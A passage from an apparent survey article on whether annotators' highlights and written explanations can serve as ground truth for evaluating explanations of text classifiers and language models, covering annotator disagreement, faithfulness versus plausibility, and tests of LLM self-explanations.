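When all four people chose the same label, a quarter of the pairs of explanations in VariErr NLI and more than a third in LiveNLI were of different kinds. When the four used all three labels, half or more of the pairs were still of the same kind. If annotators had chosen kinds of explanation at random, but with the same overall preferences, far fewer pairs would have matched, about 23% in VariErr NLI and 18% in LiveNLI. The differences between the LiveNLI rows may not mean much, because they come from only 115 items.

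One sentence pair illustrates both patterns. The first sentence says that an author began with hunches about what can go wrong in agency management, and the second says that these hunches weren't realistic. Four people in LiveNLI explained their labels:

| Label | Reason, in short | Kind of reason |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | The text doesn't say whether the hunches were plausible | Not mentioned |
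| Contradicts | An author who plans to write on a topic probably knows something about it | Background knowledge |
| Contradicts | The author gave evidence, so the hunches were probably realistic | Background knowledge |
| Contradicts | The text doesn't say that the hunches were unrealistic | Not mentioned |

The annotators in the first and last rows noticed the same gap in the text but applied different rules about what a gap implies. The annotator in the last row chose the same label as the two above, but for a quite different reason. A majority vote would return "contradicts" and count all three as agreeing.

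Hong and colleagues also found that people who gave the same kind of reason agreed more on the label than people who chose the same label agreed on the kind of reason. They conclude that people differ more in their reasons than in their labels. This may be partly because there are eight kinds of reason and only three labels. Some kinds of reason also nearly determine the label. People who explain that the text doesn't mention something have usually chosen "neither", but people who choose "neither" could give several kinds of reason. With fewer kinds of reason or more labels, the result could be different.

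The differences between individuals are harder to attribute to the categories. In LiveNLI, one person inferred something from background knowledge in 54% of explanations, while two others did so in 16% and 20%, though they all explained largely the same items. The differences appear to reflect personal habits, so a reference built from a few annotators' reasons would depend on which habits those annotators had.

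### The same people with a picture instead of a text

*In the Eye of the Beholder* (Riedler, Orth and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a person's reason can change while the label stays the same. The study used 225 sentence pairs in which the first sentence was originally a photo caption. Five people judged each pair twice, first deciding whether the second sentence followed from the caption and later, with other items in between, whether it followed from the photo. They wrote a short explanation each time. In total, 21 annotators made 2,250 judgements.

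One might expect a photo to settle questions that a caption leaves open, but disagreement did not clearly fall overall. It decreased for 63 items and increased for 85. For another 22, the amount of disagreement stayed the same but the votes moved between labels. The researchers compared the explanations for these 170 items, which gave them 850 pairs of explanations, each pair by the same person:

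| | Same reason | Different reason |
|---|---|---|
| Same label | 234 | 157 |
| Different label | 14 | 414 |

They could not classify the remaining 31 pairs because the explanations were too short or too general. A second researcher independently sorted 101 of the pairs and agreed on 89% of them.

When people kept their label, they changed their reason 40% of the time. For example, one annotator twice rejected a sentence about a girl learning a new program. The annotator's reason with the caption was that the girl was playing rather than learning, but with the photo it was that her parents were not in the picture.

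Only 14 cases have a new label and the same reason, but they show directly that one person can apply a label inconsistently. For a sentence set in Colorado, an annotator first chose "neither" because the people could be in Colorado, and then chose "contradicts" because there was no evidence that they were. Both times, the reason was that the annotator didn't know where the people were.

The 40% covers only items where the pattern of votes had changed, among pairs originally labelled "neither", so it does not estimate how often people change their reasons in general. People also had new evidence the second time, so a new reason may have been appropriate. The study had no group that judged the same caption twice, and some annotators might have given a different reason even without a photo.

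### What a highlight cannot record

The clearest example of what highlights miss is a reason based on something absent from the text. Such reasons made up between 28% and 44% of each person's explanations in VariErr NLI, and between 9% and 27% in LiveNLI. An annotator can highlight the claim that lacks support, but can't mark the missing support itself. The highlight would look the same if the annotator thought the claim was false.

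Highlights also leave out background knowledge, such as the fact that race tracks are not usually in yards. Written explanations can also reveal what a person thinks a label means, as in the Colorado example, and whether they considered and rejected another reading.

Written reasons are harder to compare automatically than highlights. Hong and colleagues used a language model to measure how similar the explanations were in meaning. In VariErr NLI, the average similarity was 53% when all four people chose the same label and 48% when they used all three labels between them. Such a small difference would be of little use for deciding whether two particular people had the same reason. Sorting explanations into kinds by hand works better, but Hong and colleagues allowed only one kind per explanation, even though people can combine several. Highlights are also more practical for long reviews, where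 most of the evidence is in the text and annotators would have to write a lot to cover it all.

### Modelling each annotator's reasons

Instead of merging the reasons, a team can train a program to predict each person's label and write an explanation in that person's manner. Sarumi and colleagues tried this with the four annotators of VariErr NLI. Their classifier combines three lists of numbers for each prediction:

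**z** = [**h**; **u**; **m**],

where **h** represents the sentence pair, **u** the individual annotator, and **m** the annotator's gender, age, nationality and education. The classifier can therefore predict different labels for the same pair, depending on whose answer it is meant to reproduce.

The researchers then compared two ways of generating the explanation. The first gives a language model a written prompt with the sentences, a description of the annotator and the classifier's predicted probabilities. The second uses a small network to convert **z** into an input that the language model can use directly, so the language model has access to more than the final prediction.

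| | Macro-F1 for labels | Word overlap with the annotator's explanation | Similarity in meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier classifier, no explanations | 70.5 | – | – |
| Written prompt | 92.3 | 24.5 | 51.0 |
| Direct connection | 93.9 | 24.0 | 53.4 |

Sarumi and colleagues' description of their system doesn't support their claim that the explanations led to the much better label predictions. The language model with the written prompt doesn't influence how the classifier learns, and the researchers froze the classifier while they trained the direct connection. The improvement must have come from something else, such as different training settings for the classifier or a different way of scoring it.

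It is also uncertain how personal the generated explanations are. Their similarity to the intended annotator's explanation was 51% to 53%. Hong and colleagues found a similar figure, 53%, between explanations by different people who had chosen the same label in this dataset. The two teams may have measured similarity with different language models, so the comparison is rough, but it does not suggest that the system captures what distinguishes one annotator from another. One explanation generated from a written prompt ended with the classifier's three probabilities, which no annotator would have written.

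The annotators' personal details can't add much in this experiment because each of the four has a different combination of gender, age, nationality and education, so the details only identify the person again. The test set contains 50 sentence pairs, and the researchers did not test whether the differences between the two approaches were statistically significant.

A more direct test would compare each generated explanation with all four annotators' explanations of the same pair. If the system has learned how each annotator reasons, the explanation it generates for one annotator should usually be closer to that person's explanation than to the other three, even when all four chose the same label.

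## What merged rationales can and cannot serve as ground truth for

A team that has merged its annotators' highlights can score any explanation against the result. What the score means depends on an argument that papers rarely spell out. It runs roughly as follows:

1. People label the texts correctly.
2. The words they highlight justify those labels.
3. A classifier that labels the texts about as well as people do relies on the same words.
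4. An accurate explanation of the classifier will therefore mark those words, and an explanation that marks other words is a poor one.

Whether people label correctly depends on the task. Tan separates tasks in which a program imitates human judgement, such as labelling the sentiment of a review, from tasks in which the label comes from the outside world, such as predicting how popular a message will become or whether a medical treatment will work. People may be bad at predicting popularity, and their highlights would then support wrong answers. Sen, Samory and colleagues add that researchers sometimes use classifiers to find patterns nobody has noticed. An explanation that revealed such a pattern would score badly against human highlights because the pattern was new.

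People are usually right about sentiment, so the first step is fairly safe there. The others are harder to defend.

### Overlap and what the classifier used

As Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) point out in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, an explanation can be plausible to people without being faithful to the model, or the reverse. Suppose a classifier labels the invented review "The plot is not good only loud and very long" negative, and the explanation marks either "not good" or "The":

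| | Classifier relied on "not good" | Classifier relied on "The" |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation marks "not good" | Faithful, high overlap | Unfaithful, high overlap |
| Explanation marks "The" | Unfaithful, no overlap | Faithful, no overlap |

Within each row, overlap with human highlights is the same but faithfulness differs, so overlap alone doesn't show whether an explanation is faithful. A classifier could plausibly rely on "The". If negative reviews in the training data happened to begin with that word more often, relying on it would help the classifier get more labels right.

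A faithful explanation of a wrong prediction can also partly match the merged rationale. Suppose the classifier overlooks "not" and labels the review positive because of "good". A faithful explanation would mark only "good", and its token-F1 against the majority highlight ("not", "good", "loud", "long") would be 0.40. That equals annotator B's score against annotator A, although the classifier took "good" as praise and the annotators marked it as part of a complaint.

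Jacovi and Goldberg advise against using human labels, or human opinions of an explanation's quality, to evaluate faithfulness. Researchers need faithful explanations of wrong answers as much as of right ones. People also can't judge faithfulness by reading an explanation, because they would have to understand the model already, in which case they wouldn't need the explanation.

The two researchers also reject tests of how well people perform with the help of explanations. They imagine a system that marks random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users would learn to trust the answers with sensible-looking explanations and would make better decisions, even though no explanation reflects how the system reached its answer. The researchers suggest that a convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, for example if a judge takes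 it as the real basis for a prediction that a defendant will reoffend.

A mismatch with human highlights can still expose a classifier that relies on irrelevant words. In *Exploring the Trade-off Between Model Performance and Explanation Plausibility of Text Classifiers*, Resck, Raimundo and Poco (2024) trained a small language model to separate hateful from normal HateXplain posts. It classified 84.8% of the test posts correctly, but its explanation for one openly hateful post highlighted a word that the researchers considered unreasonable, a problem that accuracy alone would not have revealed.

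A mismatch between the merged human rationale and an explanation of the classifier's decision can reveal a problem with the classifier, but it has other possible causes. The explanation method may have failed, or the annotators may have left out good evidence. A team can narrow down the cause by deleting the words the explanation marked and running the classifier again. If the explanation marked "The" and deleting it changes the answer, the explanation was right and the classifier has a problem. Human highlights help to find suspicious cases like this, but the team still needs the deletion test to show which words the classifier used.

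The explanation method with the highest overlap is not always the most faithful by this kind of test. Qureshi and colleagues compared several methods on two datasets, HateXplain and BullySent. Attention matched the human-marked tokens best, but the classifier's confidence fell furthest when the researchers hid the words that integrated gradients ranked highest.

Overlap and faithfulness can also occur together. In the Portuguese experiments by Muscato and colleagues, the classifier with the highest token-F1 lost the most confidence when the researchers removed the words its explanation marked, and the least when they kept only those words. In English, the classifier with the highest token-F1 did best with only its marked words, but other versions lost more confidence without theirs. High overlap may indicate faithfulness in some settings, but a team can't know whether it does in a new one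 without testing both.

### The human limit on a score

Researchers often ask whether an explanation method matches human highlights as well as another person would. In the invented review, the answer depends on which highlights are used as the reference. The table compares the three annotators with a method that marks only "not good". The last column gives each annotator's mean token-F1 with the other two, and the method's mean with all three.

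| | Against the majority highlight | Against individual annotators |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| B | 0.67 | 0.37 |
| C | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Mean of the annotators | 0.76 | 0.43 |
| Method that marks "not good" | 0.67 | 0.49 |

The method looks worse than the annotators when scored against the majority, and better when scored against individuals. The comparison with the majority favors the annotators, because each annotator's own vote helped decide the reference. The comparison with individuals is fairer, but its average conceals differences between annotators. When the method and one annotator are both scored against the other two annotators, the method scores higher than B (0.73 to 0.37) but lower than A (0.33 to 0.49) and C (0.40 to 0.45). The method has the higher average only because B's highlight is so unlike the other two.

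Token-F1 gives the same result whichever highlight is treated as the reference, so 0.76 is also the majority highlight's average score against A, B and C. No other selection of words from the review scores higher. Even a perfect explanation method could not average more than 0.76 against these three people, because they disagree with one another.

A method can score 1.00 against the majority highlight however little the annotators agree, so merging hides the limit set by their disagreement but doesn't remove it. When agreement is low, three new annotators would probably produce a different majority highlight, and a method that matched the first one perfectly would score lower against the second.

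High agreement makes the reference more stable, but not necessarily correct. Mihaila treats the alphas for the checked drafts as evidence that the evaluation data are reliable. Even if the annotators had started from unmarked text, such figures would show only that different people choose similar words. The annotators could all make the same mistake, or all mark the most obvious word and miss a subtler one.

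Agreement may also be high because the task is easy. Eberle, Chalkidis and colleagues (2023), in *Rather a Nurse than a Physician*, had three people per text highlight the words that showed a short biography described someone in a given occupation, such as a dentist or a physician. Annotators agreed most about dentists, whose biographies all contained specialised words such as "dental", and least about physicians, where only half contained words like "medical" or "medicine". The best classifier also did best on dentists, with an F1 of 0.98, and worst on physicians, with 0.80. A method that only picks out professional vocabulary could match the highlights well for dentists but reveal little about how the classifier handles harder cases.

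### People and networks on the Yelp reviews

The Yelp-HAT experiment by Sen, Hartvigsen and colleagues shows that readers can easily misjudge the human limit in real data. The researchers scored a network's attention weights by the probability that a word a person marked has a higher weight than an unmarked word, so random weights would score 0.5. On 50-word reviews, two people scored 0.73 to 0.75 against each other. The best network, which reads each review in both directions, scored 0.79, but this was against the words that all three people had marked.

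The scores of 0.79 and 0.75 come from different references, so they don't show that the network beats people when the reference contains only the agreed words. The paper doesn't report how individuals score against the agreed words, but one can estimate it from the average number of words marked. By definition, each person marked all of the roughly 5 agreed words, plus 5 to 7 of the other 45. The same kind of estimate works for the union.

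| Reference | Best network | One person |
|---|---|---|
| Another individual | 0.69–0.70 | 0.73–0.75 |
| Words that all three marked | 0.79 | about 0.93 (estimated) |
| Words that anyone marked | 0.64 | about 0.76 (estimated) |

The network does worse than people in every row. In the last two rows, people have an advantage because they helped create the reference. In the first row, they have a slight disadvantage because they could only mark a word or leave it unmarked, whereas the network can rank all 50 words. The gap in that row widens with review length, to about 0.09 for reviews of 200 words.

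A second network, which reads only from left to right, was almost as accurate as the first on the short reviews (91% compared with 93%) but scored only 0.57 to 0.59 against individual annotators. In negative reviews it gave high weight to more than twice as many positive words as negative ones, while people marked five negative words for every positive one.

The low overlap may come from using attention as an explanation, rather than from the network relying on strange words to reach the right answer. Attention weights in such a network apply to its internal summary at each position, which also contains information about earlier words, so a high weight at "good" could reflect the "not" before it. Sen, Hartvigsen and colleagues conclude only that attention in the two-directional network can serve as a "human-like" explanation, and they cite other work that found attention unfaithful.

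### Whether the marked words are enough for a classifier

If good classifiers relied on the words that people mark, human highlights should do well on the tests that researchers use for faithfulness. Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, checked this on six datasets. Write *p* for the probability that a classifier gives to the label it chose for the full text. Their two measures are

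sufficiency = 1 − max(0, *p*(full text) − *p*(marked words only))

comprehensiveness = max(0, *p*(full text) − *p*(text without the marked words)).

Higher is better for both. Suppose a classifier gives the invented review a 95% probability of being negative, 90% when given only "not good", and 85% when given everything else. The highlight "not good" then has a sufficiency of 0.95 and a comprehensiveness of 0.10. It is almost enough by itself, but removing it makes little difference because the other complaints remain.

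A classifier's prediction on empty text can distort these numbers. If it gives "negative" a probability of 60% with no words as input, even an empty highlight has a sufficiency of 0.65. Carton and colleagues therefore rescale both measures so that an empty highlight gets 0 for sufficiency and the whole text gets 1 for comprehensiveness. After rescaling, "not good" has a sufficiency of (0.95 − 0.65) / 0.35 = 0.86 and a comprehensiveness of 0.10 / 0.35 = 0.29.

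The correction matters for WikiAttack, a set of Wikipedia comments in which annotators marked personal attacks. Harmless comments mostly have empty highlights. Before rescaling, these empty highlights scored higher on sufficiency than the highlights of real attacks, because the classifier labels a comment harmless by default.

Human highlights did not score consistently well on comprehensiveness or sufficiency. Before rescaling, comprehensiveness was between 0.3 and 0.5 for RoBERTa, the most accurate classifier. In five of the six datasets, RoBERTa had lower sufficiency than much simpler classifiers, so it depended more on words that people had not highlighted.

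The failures have different causes. One annotator had to show that an album came out in 1997 and marked the date but not the album's title, so RoBERTa could not connect the two. Another marked one insult but missed a second that was enough for the classifier to recognise the attack. A third correctly marked "sits" and "laying", which show that two sentences about a man on a couch conflict, but the classifier had not learned this, and the highlight had a sufficiency of only 0.002.

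Carton and colleagues also measured RoBERTa's accuracy when it saw only the marked words. Accuracy was high on the film reviews, the FEVER claims and the MultiRC reading questions. Results were mixed on e-SNLI and poor on WikiAttack and on SST, a set of film-review sentences. The SST result is weak evidence about highlighting, though, because nobody had highlighted those sentences and the researchers derived the marked words from people's sentiment ratings of each phrase.

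On e-SNLI, accuracy recovered considerably when the classifier was also trained on marked words alone, so part of the earlier loss must have come from the unfamiliar format rather than missing evidence. A classifier trained only on complete sentences may do badly with "track yard" even if those are the two words that matter.

The same effect complicates the results of Resck and colleagues. To make classifiers' explanations more sensible to people, they added a training step in which the classifier receives only the highlighted words of a post and learns to prefer them to random words from it. For the hate-speech classifier, the overlap measure AUPRC rose by 1.1 percentage points and accuracy fell by 0.8. Sufficiency improved by 0.25 and comprehensiveness fell by 0.03, which they take as a sign that the explanations remained faithful. But a classifier trained on fragments will stay confident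 when given one, whether or not its explanations have become more faithful.

In a later paper, Jacovi and Goldberg objected on ethical grounds to pursuing plausibility at all, because an explanation method designed to convince people may justify decisions with reasons the model did not use. Resck and colleagues reply that they change the classifier and leave the explanation method alone. This is a reasonable answer, provided that the method accurately identified the classifier's reasons to begin with.

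These experiments weaken the third step of the argument. If a classifier does not rely on the words people marked, an explanation method that reproduces the human highlight exactly gets a perfect overlap score but describes the classifier wrongly.

### Whether people know their own reasons

There is quite strong evidence against reading an annotator's highlight as a report of what led her to the label. It could instead be her judgement about which words support that label.

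*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) reviewed experiments in which researchers knew what had influenced people's responses because they had arranged it. In one by Bem and McConnell, participants wrote an essay against their own opinion. Those who believed they had freely chosen to write it moved towards the essay's position. When the researchers asked what they had thought a week earlier, they said they had always held their new opinion. They had not noticed the change, so they could hardly have reported its cause.

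Nisbett and Wilson conclude that people often explain their responses by applying general theories about what causes what, rather than by observing their own thinking. They expect these explanations to be right when the real cause is easy to notice and seems plausible. The word "tedious" in a negative review meets both conditions. The order of the sentences, or a name that suggests the writer's ethnicity, might influence a reader just as much but never be highlighted.

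Other psychologists disputed how far this theory applies. They objected that it did not define the mental processes in question, and a reanalysis of one of the original studies found that participants did have some access to their reasons. Even so, the theory explains why agreement between annotators is weak evidence that they know their own reasons. Three people with the same ideas about what makes a review negative would mark the same words, whatever had influenced each person's judgment.

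Tan gives a less innocent example, in which people who decide on admissions can justify a preference based on race with legitimate facts about the applicants. Tan also points out that explaining takes more understanding than predicting. Most drivers can predict that a car will start when they turn the key, but few can explain in detail why. People also readily explain wrong labels, so giving a reason doesn't show that the reason is valid.

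Eye movements offer a glimpse of what happens before anyone is asked for a reason. Eberle and colleagues combined recordings of people reading film-review sentences with other people's highlights of the same sentences and with attributions for RoBERTa. For each sentence, they kept as many of the most-viewed words, and of the words with the highest attributions, as the majority highlight contained. They then calculated Cohen's kappa:

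| Comparison | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Eye movements and highlights | 0.31 |
| Eye movements and model attributions | 0.26 |
| Highlights and model attributions | 0.46 |

Human highlights were closer to the model's attributions than to where human readers looked. This may be because the annotators and the model both had to connect words with a sentiment, and it doesn't show that the model reasons as people do. Eberle and colleagues describe highlights as a "filtered aftermath" of reasoning and warn against confusing the two. Eye movements are not a record of reasons either, since readers tend to look longer at long or unfamiliar words whatever their sentiment.

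The kappa of 0.46 is clearly above chance, unlike the models' scores in the study by Jakobsen and colleagues, which used the same film-review sentences. The results need not conflict, because Eberle's team compared one model with a majority highlight, while Jakobsen's team compared models with one annotator's highlight at a time and averaged the scores over 16 models and three datasets.

A highlight can still be a good justification. The words "not good" support the label negative whether or not A was thinking of them when she chose that label, and other people can check this. Highlights can therefore serve as a reference for which words are good evidence, but they are a poor reference for how people choose a label and a worse one for how a classifier produces one.

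### Language models that explain their own answers

A language model can label a text and then list the words that supposedly led to the label. Brandl and Eberle compared these self-explanations with human highlights for four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, far smaller than the strongest current systems. The table gives the range of kappa between the models' highlights and the merged human highlights.

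| Texts | Kappa |
|---|---|
| English film-review sentences | mostly 0.4–0.6 |
| News articles, excessive overtime | 0.21–0.48 |
| News articles, physical and sexual violence | 0.27–0.41 |
| News articles, abusive working and living conditions | 0.19–0.27 |
| News articles, abuse of vulnerability | 0.12–0.17 |
| Evidence for climate claims | 0.12–0.24 |

The models came closest to people on short texts with obvious keywords. On the climate claims, their agreement with the annotators was below even the annotators' modest agreement with one another (0.36). The figures cover only texts the models classified correctly. For abuse of vulnerability, where the models' macro-F1 was between 0.25 and 0.57, this excludes many of the cases where a user would most want an explanation.

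Brandl and Eberle also hid words from the models to test faithfulness, and found that self-explanations did at least as well as human highlights and better than two attribution methods. The comparison favours the self-explanations and human highlights, though, because the researchers searched for the order of hiding their words that hurt the model most. For the attribution methods, they used the order given by each method. The effect of hiding the self-explanations' words was much weaker in random order. The attribution methods also gave a lot of weight to technical markers, such as the one that opens the text, which the model needs but no person would highlight.

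Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, tested explanations in a different form. Each of ten models, with between 1 billion and more than 70 billion parameters, labelled a film review or a pair of sentences. It then had to change the text as little as possible so that it would give a different label itself. The researchers measured faithfulness as the share of edits that did change the model's own label. They measured human overlap as the share of edits that fell on human-marked words:

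human overlap = edits on marked words / all edits.

Suppose a model rewrote the invented review as "The plot is good only funny and pleasantly long", deleting "not" and replacing "loud" and "very". Two of the three edits change words in the majority highlight, so the overlap is 0.67.

Larger models did better on both faithfulness and human overlap, which had correlations of 0.87 and 0.78 with model size. Faithfulness rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling in size. Overlap is therefore a fair guide to faithfulness when comparing models of different sizes.

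Overlap with human-marked words is a bad guide to choosing a prompt. When Kalyvas and colleagues told the models to identify the key words before editing, the edits landed on human-marked words more often but changed the models' own labels less often. They suggest that the prompt pushed the models towards words that look like evidence. Choosing the prompt by overlap would therefore have favoured the less faithful explanations, although the abstract reports only that faithfulness did not consistently improve.

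The faithfulness measure also has a flaw, because an edit can change the label without changing the reasons for the original one. For example, a model could leave every complaint in a negative review and add "but I loved it" at the end. The label might well become positive, and the edit would count as faithful without showing why the original was negative.

Researchers can also test self-explanations without any human highlights. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) checks whether a model's explanations mention the concepts that most affect its answers. It finds that explanations can be plausible but unfaithful, and warns that such explanations can make users overconfident. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports more encouraging results. In its tests, other models predicted how a model would answer related questions, with and without its explanation. Explanations raised prediction accuracy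 by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points and, for the best models, corrected about a third of the wrong predictions.

These findings are compatible because an explanation can leave out an important influence and still contain enough truth to improve a prediction. But we can't infer either result from how human the explanation looks. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) makes the related point that a sensible reason is evidence that a model can write reasons, not that it has found what drove the decision.

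### Uses that survive the objections

Sen, Samory and colleagues raise most of the objections above, including disagreement between annotators, unclear instructions and the neglect of wrong predictions. They also object that overlap treats all marked words as equally important. Suppose an annotator marks "not", "too" and "bad" in "He's not too bad". An explanation that marks "not" and "bad" and one that marks "too" and "bad" both have a token-F1 of 0.80, but the second omits the negation. Human highlights can also omit important words. For the sentence "women are terrible drivers", someone might mark only "terrible" as the reason it is sexist, and a classifier that learned from this would miss the generalisation about women.

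Highlights remain a reasonable measure of plausibility, as long as the annotators resemble the people who will read the explanations. Jakobsen found that groups differ in how closely they match one another, which is a reason to check this. Overlap with the highlights is still only a substitute for asking readers. An explanation that marks "loud" and "long" might convince most people that the review is negative, even though it misses half of the majority highlight.

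An explanation can also convince people of a wrong answer. Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025), in *Arguments that Alter Minds*, asked people to rate answers to common-sense questions from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely). When a wrong answer came with a language model's argument for it, its average rating rose by almost half a point. Arguments for correct answers lowered their ratings, perhaps because calling an obvious answer "plausible" makes it sound less certain. The task was not text classification, but a team that optimises explanations for plausibility alone also risks making wrong answers more convincing.

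The case for using human highlights as ground truth is strongest when the task is to find the evidence. If a doctor wants the sentences in an article that report a treatment's effect, the human-marked sentences are the correct answer, provided the annotators marked all the relevant ones. How the program found its sentences doesn't matter, so the highlights don't need to represent its reasoning.

Human-marked evidence can also help diagnose errors. *Retrieving Versus Understanding Extractive Evidence in Few-Shot Learning* (2025) compares the passages that language models quote for their labels with human-marked evidence in five datasets. If a model quotes "not good" but labels a review positive, it has found the evidence and apparently misread it, and a person who checks the quotation can correct the label. If the model quotes only "The plot", the person has to read the whole review. This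 works even if the quotation doesn't reveal how the model reached its label, because the person checks the label against the text.

Rationales can also be used to train a classifier, since a highlight can help without being complete or being the annotator's real reason. Sen, Samory and colleagues add uses that involve no model explanations. Annotators can show one another their reasons when they disagree, and developers can use the reasons to find gaps in the definition of a class before they train anything. If two people mark the same insult but disagree about whether it is hateful, the definition probably needs work.

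The paper is less consistent about content moderators. It first argues that they can't learn much from overlap about ideas as contested as sexism or hate speech, but later suggests that they compare a model's reasons with human ones, using measures that weight some words more than others. Weighting would help with a phrase like "not too bad", but not with a dispute over what counts as hateful. A moderator facing such a dispute would need to see each annotator's label and reasons, which a merged highlight no longer contains.
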